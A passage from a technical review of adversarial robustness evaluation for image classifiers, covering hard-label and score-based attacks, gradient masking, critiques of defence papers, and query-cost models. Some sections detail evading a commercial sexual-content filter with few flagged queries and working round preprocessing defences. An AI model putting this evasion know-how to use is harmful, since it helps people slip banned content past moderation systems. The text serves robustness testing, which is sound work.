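Their results for that model also suggest how much access to gradients helps an attacker. With 5,000 queries, the Square Attack alone left 46.8% robust accuracy, 19.2 points more than the full AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 63.4%, so the Square Attack's ASR was about 26% and AutoAttack's about 56%. The Square Attack's rate was therefore nearly half of AutoAttack's, compared with a little over a third in RobustBlack. The larger query budget may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and images.

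The quality of the search can change the measured robust accuracy even when access stays the same. Across 43 models, the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, while Auto-PGD with an untargeted form of the score-ratio loss left 48.53% with the same number of steps. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD left 89.48% and the targeted version left 0.00%, although both used the model's weights. The Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, left 35.82% on the same defence. A tester with full access and the wrong loss would therefore have reported a figure more than 50 points higher than a tester with access only to scores.

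The attack with less access did better in other cases too. On all nine models that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, the Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks or tied for it.

SignFlip fell similarly short in RobustBlack, where its success rate on the ResNet-50 without adversarial training did not exceed 40%. LGV succeeded on 90.11% of the images, so at least that share had an adversarial example within the limit, and SignFlip failed to find one for at least half of all the images. A hard-label attacker with LGV's substitute model could have sent the image LGV produced as the first query.

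The same reasoning applies to Swin-L, the best-defended model. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary substitute with an adversarially trained one, the transfer attack VMI-FGSM succeeded on 8.95% of images. It built the adversarial images without querying Swin-L. SignFlip succeeded on 1.65% with 1,000 queries. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore exceed 1.65% if they can obtain a suitable substitute.

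Finding a suitable substitute model takes some knowledge of the target. Adversarially trained substitutes raised attack success against robust models by about 6.4 points on average, but lowered it by about 35 points against an ordinary ResNet-50. Attackers described as "black-box" in paper titles can therefore have very different chances of success, depending on what they know or guess about the target's training.

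It remains unknown what a label-only attacker without a substitute model could achieve in 1,000 queries. RobustBlack includes only one pure hard-label attack, and it tests a doubled query budget for BASES and TREMBA but not for SignFlip.

### When extra information doesn't help

Suya and colleagues compared hard-label and score-based attacks with equal query budgets. At 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every class's score nearly always succeeded. The budget can't explain this gap, but the two kinds of attack also used different search methods.

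The results were less orderly between those two levels of access, where a service returns scores for only its top few labels. Clarifai, for instance, returns at most 200. Only one of the 164 attacks in the survey was explicitly designed for this top-*k* setting, a version of NES, which estimates gradients from scores. Suya and colleagues built a second by adapting the Square Attack. They tested both in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, where each reply contained the top label and its score.

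The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES, but SignFlip, which doesn't use the scores, mostly beat the adapted Square Attack. SignFlip may not have led at every query budget, since the paper also reports over 30% for the adapted attack when discussing the 20% that hard-label attacks reach in 10,000 queries.

Targeted attacks are difficult partly because a top-1 reply includes the target label's score only when that label already ranks first. The attacker has to start from an image of the target class and keep that label on top while moving the image closer to the original. SignFlip already does this using only labels, and an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run SignFlip. The best possible attack with top-*k* scores is therefore at least as strong as the best possible attack with labels only. If a test shows otherwise, the top-*k* attack is using the scores poorly, and the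 tester should report the hard-label result as the stronger one.

Attacks can waste substitute models in the same way. The survey describes ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four substitutes and needed 1,242 queries on average. The original paper compared it with the Square Attack, which used no substitutes and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then tried building a picture on the substitutes, sending it, and running the Square Attack only if the picture failed. This simple combination needed only 117 queries on average, which shows that ODS-RGF's advantage had come from having substitutes, even though it used them poorly.

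### Can white-box results stand in for black-box ones?

Djilani and colleagues argue that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, because models that resist AutoAttack also tend to resist attackers who don't have the model's weights. Their Square Attack results support this well. The paper tabulates these results for seven of the nine models, which rank in the same order of resistance as under AutoAttack.

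SignFlip's results agree less closely with AutoAttack's. SignFlip does separate the three older models, with success rates of 3.79% to 4.60%, from the four newer ones, with rates of 1.28% to 1.65%. It ranks the newer models in a different order than AutoAttack does, but their SignFlip rates differ by at most 0.37 percentage points, or fewer than 20 of the 5,000 images. AutoAttack's success rates on those four models are also close, from 25.95% to 28.01%.

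The clearest exception is the defence ranked second on the leaderboard, an ensemble that mixes a robust model with an ordinary one to keep clean accuracy high. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate for any of the nine models. BASES succeeded on 4.77%, but this was its highest rate against any of the nine, compared with 1.26% on Swin-L and 2.83% on the ResNet-50 ranked 18th. Several plain transfer attacks also did better against the ensemble than against the ResNet-50.

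The proxy claim depends heavily on whether this one model, an ensemble, is included. Across the other eight models, the rank correlation between AutoAttack's and BASES's success rates (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) is about 0.90. Adding the ensemble lowers it to about 0.33.

Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ensemble is vulnerable because its ordinary half resembles the attackers' ordinary substitutes. Another of their experiments fits that explanation: when they added adversarially trained substitutes, BASES succeeded on 11.77% of images against the ensemble and 12.55% against Swin-L, so the ensemble was no longer the weaker of the two. The ensemble's weakness seems to depend on its resemblance to the attacker's substitutes, which a test that attacks the ensemble's own weights wouldn't reveal.

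The ensemble's 4.77% under BASES is still far below its 25.48% under AutoAttack. An AutoAttack result can reasonably be used as a cautious estimate of the risk from weaker attackers, but it's a less reliable guide to which of two models they would find easier to attack. The evidence for using AutoAttack as a proxy also comes almost entirely from adversarially trained models, including two that rely on extra measures. We can infer little from it about defences that work by making gradients useless.

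### Which attacker should the figure describe?

One view is that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker anyone can construct. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that defences have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and supports this by getting around seven of the nine defences it examined from a single 2018 conference. AutoAttack's results also support this view, since its better search lowered many of the figures reported for the 49 published models. Full access gives the tester the most information to search with, so the figure is less likely to fall sharply when somebody publishes a better attack. The figure also doesn't depend on guessing which substitutes an attacker might have.

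The opposing view, best known from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, is based on what attackers have been seen to do. As Suya and colleagues summarise it, real attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate, and they care about the total effort an attack takes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

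In network intrusion detection, where a model looks for hostile traffic, attackers have less access than gradient attacks assume. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a real attacker doesn't have the detector's gradients, and these systems aren't designed to take queries from outsiders. The measurements they use also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper describes blind changes, made without knowledge of the model or replies from it, as the most practical attack. On that view, resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

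*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes a related criticism about image models. The standard test measures how many altered test images a network still classifies correctly, but it's unclear how this relates to a deployed vision system, whose attackers can use methods other than adversarial examples.

The lack of known gradient attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who discover that an input got past a filter often can't tell how it was made, and an attack that nobody notices can't be studied. The argument also counts against much of the hard-label research, because an attacker who prefers easy, blind changes won't run a 1,000-query search for every image either. The closest attack in RobustBlack is probably the universal perturbation, a single change prepared in advance and added to every image. It succeeded on 1.02% of images against the ResNet-50 and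 0.21% against Swin-L.

When comparing defences, the case for giving the attacker full access is stronger, because a ranking based on SignFlip alone could change with the next hard-label attack. For the operator of a service that returns only labels, the 8.95% that a transfer attack achieved against Swin-L is a better starting point than SignFlip's 1.65%. If the weights leaked, AutoAttack's 25.98% would become the relevant figure.

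## Hard-label attacks as a test for masked gradients

A defence can stop gradient attacks without removing any adversarial examples. PGD follows the model's gradients, so if those gradients are zero, random or misleading, PGD may never reach the decision boundary, even when it is close. This is called gradient masking, and a tester who misses it overestimates the model's robust accuracy. Hard-label attacks don't use the model's gradients, so they can help a tester tell whether a gradient attack failed because the model is robust or because its gradients are masked.

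### How a model hides its gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes of gradient masking in published defences: very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode, steps with no usable derivative, and randomness.

Gradients can also vanish because the model's confidence saturates, which is why multiplying every score by 100 stops PGD with the cross-entropy loss. With top scores of 10 for "panda" and 7 for "gibbon", the model gives "panda" about 95% confidence, and the gradient is proportional to the remaining 5%. Multiplying the scores by 100 shrinks that remainder to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, but it doesn't move the decision boundary. Saturation can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two trained ballot classifiers and traced them to the limits of computer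 arithmetic. Its models often gave one label a confidence of exactly 1.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a value almost never alters the rounded result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives an attacker no useful information. But rounding barely limits how much the attacker can change the image. If the limit is 8/255 (0.031) per value and the values are evenly spread, the attacker can push about 22% of them over a rounding threshold in a chosen direction, and each of those jumps by 0.143. The average change across all values is 0.031, the same as without rounding.

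Rounding gives real protection when most values lie far from the thresholds. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) attacked Sabre, a defence that processes pictures before an adversarially trained network classifies them. One version rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3, the usual limit, can't move a value from 0 past the threshold at 0.5. The attack succeeded on 21% of images against this version, and on 100% when the defence rounded to the nearest tenth.

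Networks can also learn to mask their gradients when nothing in them was designed to do so. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples from FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. The network correctly classified 71% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 77% of pictures altered by FGSM and none of those altered by PGD.

Saturation alone leaves every label unchanged, so with the same random draws, a hard-label attack would follow the same path to the same altered picture. Rounding changes some labels, but the attack only has to find where the label changes and doesn't need a slope leading there. Rounding may slow HopSkipJump more than RayS, because HopSkipJump's tiny test moves can disappear in the rounding, while RayS moves every value by the full distance. Randomness is a problem for hard-label attacks too, because it makes labels near the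 boundary vary between queries.

Like hard-label attacks, score-based attacks don't need the model's gradients, but gradient masking can still defeat them. If a network's confidence is exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, a small trial change to the input alters no score. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack, and note that a defence is less likely to block a hard-label attack by accident.

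### Defensive distillation

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier gradient attacks to 0.5%. The defence trains its networks with a temperature *T*, which divides the scores before the network turns them into confidences. At test time the temperature goes back to 1, so the scores entering the final step are *T* times larger than in training and the confidences saturate near 0 or 1.

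The table gives the median size, over 1,000 images, of the change each attack needed on standard and distilled networks. Size is the squared L2 norm of the change divided by the number of values in the image.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 | fails | 0.000025 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

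The square roots of these figures give the typical change per value, which rose from 0.060 to 0.065 on MNIST (8%) and from 0.0024 to 0.0036 on CIFAR-10 (about 50%). Brendel and colleagues describe the sizes as fairly similar, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. Even so, 0.0036 is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the distilled CIFAR-10 network was still very easy to fool.

Gradient attacks also recover almost completely if they use the raw scores instead of the saturated confidences. But someone first has to work out where the gradient disappears, whereas the Boundary Attack broke the defence without that knowledge.

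### Five published defences under RayS

In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) tested their hard-label attack on five published defences for CIFAR-10. Two were well established, standard adversarial training and the related method TRADES. The other three were newer, and their papers claimed better results. Chen and Gu used 1,000 random test images, an L∞ limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack. The score-gap version of PGD compares the score of the correct label with those of the wrong ones.

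| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with score-gap loss, 100 steps | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

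Against the two established defences, RayS broke slightly fewer images than PGD, as one would expect from an attack that sees only labels. The three newer defences had higher robust accuracy than both under PGD, but RayS lowered it by a further 17.6, 25.9 and 28.4 percentage points. All three ended up below standard adversarial training.

Attacks that used the model's scores missed much of this. On adversarial interpolation, the Square Attack left 69.0% robust accuracy and SignHunter, another score-based attack, left 73.6%. Each figure is close to that of PGD with the same kind of loss. Chen and Gu suggest that the loss functions were misleading. A model can give two altered images the same confidence in the correct label, and so the same cross-entropy loss, even when one has a much stronger rival label and is closer to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem because it doesn't use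 a loss function.

Chen and Gu also introduced the average decision boundary distance, which is the mean L∞ distance from a test picture to the nearest decision boundary. It covers all test pictures, including those whose boundary lies beyond ε, which an average over successful attacks would leave out. Under RayS, the three newer defences had average distances of 0.029 to 0.031, compared with 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES. Weaker searches gave larger distances for the adversarially trained network, 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.202 with Sign-OPT.

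RayS probably still overstated the robustness of the newer defences. Gomes tested feature scattering and adversarial interpolation with AutoAttack at almost the same limit and found 39% robust accuracy for each.

### What each outcome proves

An attacker with the model's weights can do everything that a hard-label attacker can, simply by ignoring the weights. Let *W* be the set of pictures that a white-box attack breaks, *H* the set that a hard-label attack breaks and *V* the set that really have an adversarial example within the limit. Then:

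$$W \cup H \subseteq V$$

For any picture in *H* but not in *W*, the white-box attack missed an adversarial example. Masking is a likely reason, though a bad step length or a bug could also be responsible. If *H* contains nothing outside *W*, this hard-label attack found nothing new, but both attacks may still have missed many pictures in *V*.

PGD and a hard-label attack have to be compared picture by picture. Suppose PGD breaks 50 of 100 pictures and the hard-label attack breaks 30, ten of which PGD missed. Then at least 60 pictures have adversarial examples, so PGD's figure of 50% robust accuracy is at least ten points too high. Comparing only the totals would hide this error, because PGD breaks more pictures overall.

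Several recent papers use the comparison to argue that masking is absent. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker on most of the models, which the paper reads as "confirming there is no gradient masking" in them. The comparison did reveal masking in the one exception. But SPSA used only 16 samples per estimate for most models, so it may have been too weak to reveal masking in the others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is more careful, and describes the Square Attack's weaker results as consistent with an absence of masking.

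Gomes's results include a counterexample to the stronger claim. On a network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, PGD left 11.5% robust accuracy and SPSA left 41%, even with 256 samples per estimate. By the kernel paper's reasoning, this network wasn't masking its gradients, yet AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. SPSA also gave little sign that the two defences RayS had exposed were weak. It left 73% on adversarial interpolation and 67% on feature scattering, each half a point less than PGD.

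An attack's failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack usually succeeds against weak models. Chen and Gu ran HopSkipJump with up to 10,000 queries on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, at an L∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 19.9% of images, while RayS succeeded on 99.8% and PGD on all. A 20% success rate for HopSkipJump against a defended network in the same test would therefore be no evidence that the defence worked.

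The result of a hard-label attack on a defended model is easier to interpret alongside the result of the same attack on an undefended one. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) measured how much nine defences improved security over an undefended network under black-box attack. Seven improved it by less than 25%.

### Low success against a malware detector

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) defends a malware detector that works on 2,381 numerical features of a program. The defence runs the detector ten times with random parts of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain it is. It rounds the features more coarsely when the uncertainty is high, and gives more weight to a separate analysis of the raw program. Rounding and randomness are both known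 causes of gradient masking.

In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's tests, gradient attacks succeeded on 31.2% to 37.2% of samples. To rule out gradient masking, they also ran the Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump with up to 3,000. The Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% of samples, using 2,847 queries on average, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 18.7%, using 1,923 on average. They conclude that the consistent results indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

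These results don't support that conclusion. Two query-limited attacks did worse than the gradient attacks, which can happen whether or not a model masks its gradients. The paper also gives no success rates for the Square Attack or HopSkipJump on the undefended detector. If HopSkipJump would have succeeded on 90% of samples there, the defence made a large difference, but at 20% it made almost none.

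The average query counts suggest that both attacks ran out of queries too early. HopSkipJump failed on 81.3% of samples. If each failure had counted as the full budget of 3,000 queries, the average would have been at least 2,439, so the reported 1,923 probably covers only successful attacks. Those successes used an average of 64% of the budget, and the Square Attack's used 57%. Averages above half the budget suggest that the attacks were still succeeding at a steady rate when they ran out of queries. By contrast, when Chen and Gu ran RayS on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 10,000 queries, half of its successes took fewer than 350.

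Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran one attack designed for their defence. It approximated a gradient through the rounding and averaged over the random draws. This is the most relevant of their tests, but it was limited to only 50 queries and succeeded on 31.5% of samples, while the standard Carlini–Wagner attack reached 37.2%. An attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that wasn't, so this one probably needed more work. They also attribute their results against the Carlini–Wagner attack to "gradient disruption" from the rounding, which is a description of masking.

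Their conclusion would have been better supported if the Square Attack and HopSkipJump had often succeeded against the undefended detector under the same limits, and if their success rate against the defended detector had levelled off well before the queries ran out. The tailored attack would also have needed to match the standard attacks and stop improving with more steps. Repeating the tests with the random draws fixed would have helped, as would listing any samples that only the gradient-free attacks broke.

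### Companion checks

A hard-label attack is one of several checks for a failing gradient attack. Another is to remove the perturbation limit, since every attack should then reach 100% success. In L∞, a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Sabre's original paper reported about 92.7% accuracy at that limit, which Carlini lists among the paper's impossible results. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally has no fixed limit, but in the malware study it succeeded on only 72.6% of samples against the undefended detector. If it ran without a limit there, it wasn't working properly.

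Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. If it does, the first run was too short. But an attack that finds no more may still overestimate robustness. On adversarial interpolation, raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 75.6% to 75.3%, while RayS lowered it to 46.9%.

The most important check is to adapt the attack to the defence. For a defence that passes a picture *x* through a non-differentiable step *g* before the classifier *f*, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* replaces the missing gradient with an approximation:

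$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attack runs the picture through the real defence but computes the gradient as if *g* had left the picture unchanged. This works if *g* changes the picture only slightly, as rounding and noise removal usually do. For random defences, the attack averages the gradient over many draws.

Sabre shows why the approximation has to be used in the right place. The original evaluation applied it to a processing step that already had a usable gradient, which weakened the attack. When Carlini removed it, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a limit of 8/255. A later version of Sabre rounded its inputs to eight levels, so PGD got a gradient of zero and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini switched off the rounding while building the altered pictures and switched it back on for the final test, and accuracy was again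 0%. The original evaluation had included no hard-label attack. A strong one would probably have exposed the false 90%, since every picture tested had an adversarial example within the limit.

The outcome can also depend on the perturbation limit. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct images before classifying them. For its most robust defence, PGD with the true gradients was generally the strongest attack or close to it, which suggested little masking. At the larger limit of 16/255, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better.

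A defence can pass all the usual checks even when its apparent gain comes from masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence's own paper reported none of five common warning signs, including black-box attacks beating white-box ones. In one of Popovic and colleagues' tests, the noise raised robust accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.4%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, robust accuracy fell to 42.6%, lower than without the defence.

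## Query costs and defences in deployed systems

Robustness figures for hard-label attacks are usually reported with a query count that weights all queries equally. On a deployed system, some queries can have much worse consequences for the attacker than others. Someone trying to post a forbidden picture on a social network can upload harmless pictures without penalty, but each picture the filter catches counts as a violation, and they can lose their account after a few violations.

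### Flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query "flagged" if the model assigns it to a class that the system blocks. They define the attacker's cost as:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here *c*₀ is the base cost of any query, such as a fee or bandwidth, and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged query. When the attacker is trying to get a forbidden picture past the filter, a flagged query is one that the model classifies correctly.

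To count both kinds, they ran untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and treated each image's original label as the blocked class. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L∞ distance of 8/255.

| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
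| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| L∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| L∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Under L∞, HopSkipJump needs about 11 times as many queries as RayS in total, but only about 7 times as many flagged queries. If each flagged query adds ten times the base cost, the total cost is 2,768 units for RayS and 21,481 for HopSkipJump, a ratio of 7.8. The Boundary Attack's advantage over Opt shrinks even more when only flagged queries are counted. It needs less than half as many queries as Opt in total, but 77% as many flagged ones.

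Platforms publish few details of their filters, so the true costs of queries are hard to know. Debenedetti and colleagues made an educated guess from published rules. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed up to 1,000 photos in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They estimated that a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, assuming that opening new accounts is the attacker's main expense and that the attack should take no more than a few days.

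"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" introduces "stealthy" versions of hard-label attacks, which make more queries in total but have fewer of them flagged. It tests one on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. To reach a median L∞ distance of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while stealthy RayS needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The stealthy version is worse by total queries, but if an account becomes unusable after seven violations, it needs about 12 accounts per picture, compared with about 25 for ordinary RayS.

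The right costs vary between systems, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report both query counts. Readers can then enter the costs for a particular service into the formula. Under this formula, a transfer attack has almost no cost.

### When ordinary queries add up

Reducing flagged queries can require far more unflagged ones. Under L2, the stealthy version of HopSkipJump made 1.56 times fewer flagged queries than the original (roughly 611 compared with 953) but about 1,419 times more unflagged ones (roughly 1.13 million compared with 799). If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the stealthy version costs nearly twice as much as the original. At 10,000 times, it costs about a quarter less. The estimated range of this cost ratio on real platforms is therefore too wide to determine which attack is cheaper.

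Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as free. Their example is an attacker on X, formerly Twitter, who makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. The flagged queries use up about 10 accounts, while the unflagged ones require about 400 because of the daily limit of 2,400 posts per account. The second figure assumes that the attacker opens a new account on reaching the limit, and an attacker who waited for the next day's allowance would need fewer.

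They give an unflagged query a cost of 1 and a flagged query a cost of *c*\*, and design attacks for any value of *c*\*. Binary search keeps the number of queries low, but about half of them are flagged, so it's no longer the cheapest search when the two replies have different prices. To locate the boundary to a precision of τ, binary search has an expected cost of order *c*\* log(1/τ). Salmani and colleagues prove an upper bound for their own search:

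$$O\!\left(c^{*}\,\log_{(c^{*}+1)}(1/\tau)\right)$$

The saving grows with log(*c*\* + 1). In their tests with *c*\* = 1,000, the query cost of binary search was about 2.5 times as high. They also adapted HopSkipJump's direction-estimation step, and this change matters more because that step uses most of the queries.

The next table shows the median L2 distance that each version of HopSkipJump reached on one of their networks. The third column roughly converts cost to queries, assuming half the queries are flagged.

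| *c*\* | Cost budget | Approximate number of queries | Original HopSkipJump | Cost-aware HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The adaptation makes little difference when flagged queries cost only twice as much as others. At a ratio of 100, a tester who used the original attack would report more than double the distance, making the model look more than twice as robust at that cost. Salmani and colleagues report gains of up to 40% in some settings, though these rows show reductions of about half at the two highest ratios. Their theory assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat near the picture, which may not hold for every model.

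The measured cost of breaking a model, like its measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound, because an attack better suited to the system's prices might cost less.

### Time, money and file formats

A model on a researcher's own graphics card can answer more than 100 queries a second. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) reports that cloud services typically take 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer and charge around $1 per 1,000 requests. At one second each, 10,000 queries for a single image take 2.8 hours and cost about $10, while the same queries take less than two minutes locally.

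Wu and colleagues conclude that online attacks pose a limited practical threat, partly because generating several pictures could take hours. How much that delay matters depends on the attack and on the attacker's patience. RayS's 328 queries would take five and a half minutes and cost 33 cents, and even 2.8 hours isn't long for somebody who needs only one picture to get through. Requests for different pictures can also run in parallel, as Wu and colleagues point out.

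Delay and price are a bigger obstacle to researchers. Testing 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each would take 116 days if the queries ran one after another, and would cost about $10,000. Earlier hard-label attacks on commercial services used only three to five images, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to this expense. Most published figures therefore come from local copies.

Tests on a local copy can understate the safety of the deployed system even if the weights are identical. Local tests often add the adversarial perturbation directly to the network's input, after the image has been resized. Customers of a cloud service instead upload a file, often a JPEG, whose compression may discard part of the perturbation, and the service then resizes the image. Wu and colleagues found that some attack code sent pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can contain and a real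 service would reject.

One study compared three score-based attacks on local models and through cloud interfaces, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an L∞ limit of 0.05. The Square Attack and the Bandits Attack, which estimates gradients from scores, had much lower success rates in the cloud. A weaker attack, SimBA, succeeded on only about 5% of pictures in either setting. Hard-label attackers face the same encoding and resizing, but these results don't show how much their success rates would fall.

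The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked accepts only 8-bit images, so the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255, and RayS can't detect any smaller reduction in the L∞ distance. RayS reached a distance of 8/255 in 328 queries on the local ResNet-50, and 32/255 in 225 queries on the commercial detector. The researchers considered rounding to 8 bits the likely reason that the service was so much harder to evade, but the models and images also differed, so rounding may explain only part of the gap.

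### Preprocessing before the model

Cropping, resizing and compression turn many different pictures into the same input for the network. A hard-label attacker who makes a small change and gets the same label back concludes that the boundary is further away, but this preprocessing may have removed the change before the network received the picture.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how preprocessing affects hard-label attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18. In their headline comparison, a standard attack needed an average L2 change of 3.7 against the network alone and 28.5 with a single preprocessing step in front of it, more than seven times as much. They tuned each attack's settings separately for each preprocessor and reported the best result, so poor settings don't explain the difference. Running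 the attacks for longer didn't remove it.

Part of their results table shows untargeted attacks that took no account of the preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 pixels | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Resizing from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224 by keeping single pixels | 21.2 | 24.8 | 16.5 |

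Simple geometry accounts for nearly all of these increases. An attack that doesn't know which pixels the network sees spreads its change over all of them. The L2 length of an evenly spread change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the wasted part lengthens it by this factor:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{pixels in the uploaded picture}}{\text{pixels that reach the network}}}$$

For cropping, the predicted factor is 256/224, or 1.14, and HopSkipJump's distance rose by a factor of 1.17. For resizing, the predicted factor is 1,024/224, or 4.57. Multiplying HopSkipJump's distance of 3.6 by this factor gives 16.5, which matches the measured value. The same calculation gives 21.0 for the Boundary Attack, compared with a measured 21.2, and 26.1 for Sign-OPT, compared with a measured 24.8.

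Cropping increases the measured distance without making the system more robust, because the smallest change that fools it doesn't need to touch any pixel that the network ignores. When Sitawarin and colleagues used attacks that took the cropping into account, the distances returned to 4.6, 5.8 and 3.6, almost the same as without preprocessing. They report that a few hundred queries are often enough to identify a common preprocessor, and that an attacker can reuse the result on many pictures. Even their least efficient preprocessor-aware attack did better than every unaware one. Anyone testing a deployed system would therefore gain more from finding out how it prepares its inputs than from switching to a newer attack.

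JPEG compression is harder to analyse because the detail it discards depends on the image. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that read a screenshot and return the coordinates of the button to click. The attack succeeded on about 75% of inputs to one model, OS-Atlas, but on fewer than 21% after JPEG compression or a slight blur. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%. The attack did not take either step into account when altering the screenshots. *MissClick* warns that the result doesn't establish robustness against an attack that does, and the same caveat applies to most claims for preprocessing defences.

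Some results against JPEG are too erratic to measure robustness. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) compressed pictures only when the network's confidence was below a threshold, then ran SurFree, a hard-label attack that relies on the same picture always getting the same label. For one CIFAR-100 network, SurFree failed on 51% of pictures at a threshold of 0.8, 94% at 0.9, 85% at 0.97 and 49% at 0.99. Each figure comes from 100 pictures, so chance alone would typically shift it by about five points. Clean accuracy stayed at 56–57% throughout. Such small changes to the threshold are unlikely to have made the network so much safer and then so much weaker again. More likely, the compression sometimes disrupts SurFree's search, in which case the 94% greatly overstates safety.

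### Random noise

A system can also add random noise to every picture before classifying it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Its total L2 length is about 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.8, but it typically moves the picture only about 0.05 towards or away from a flat boundary, because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. A picture 0.15 from the boundary gets the label from the other side about once in 740 queries. At a distance of 0.005, this happens 46% of the time.

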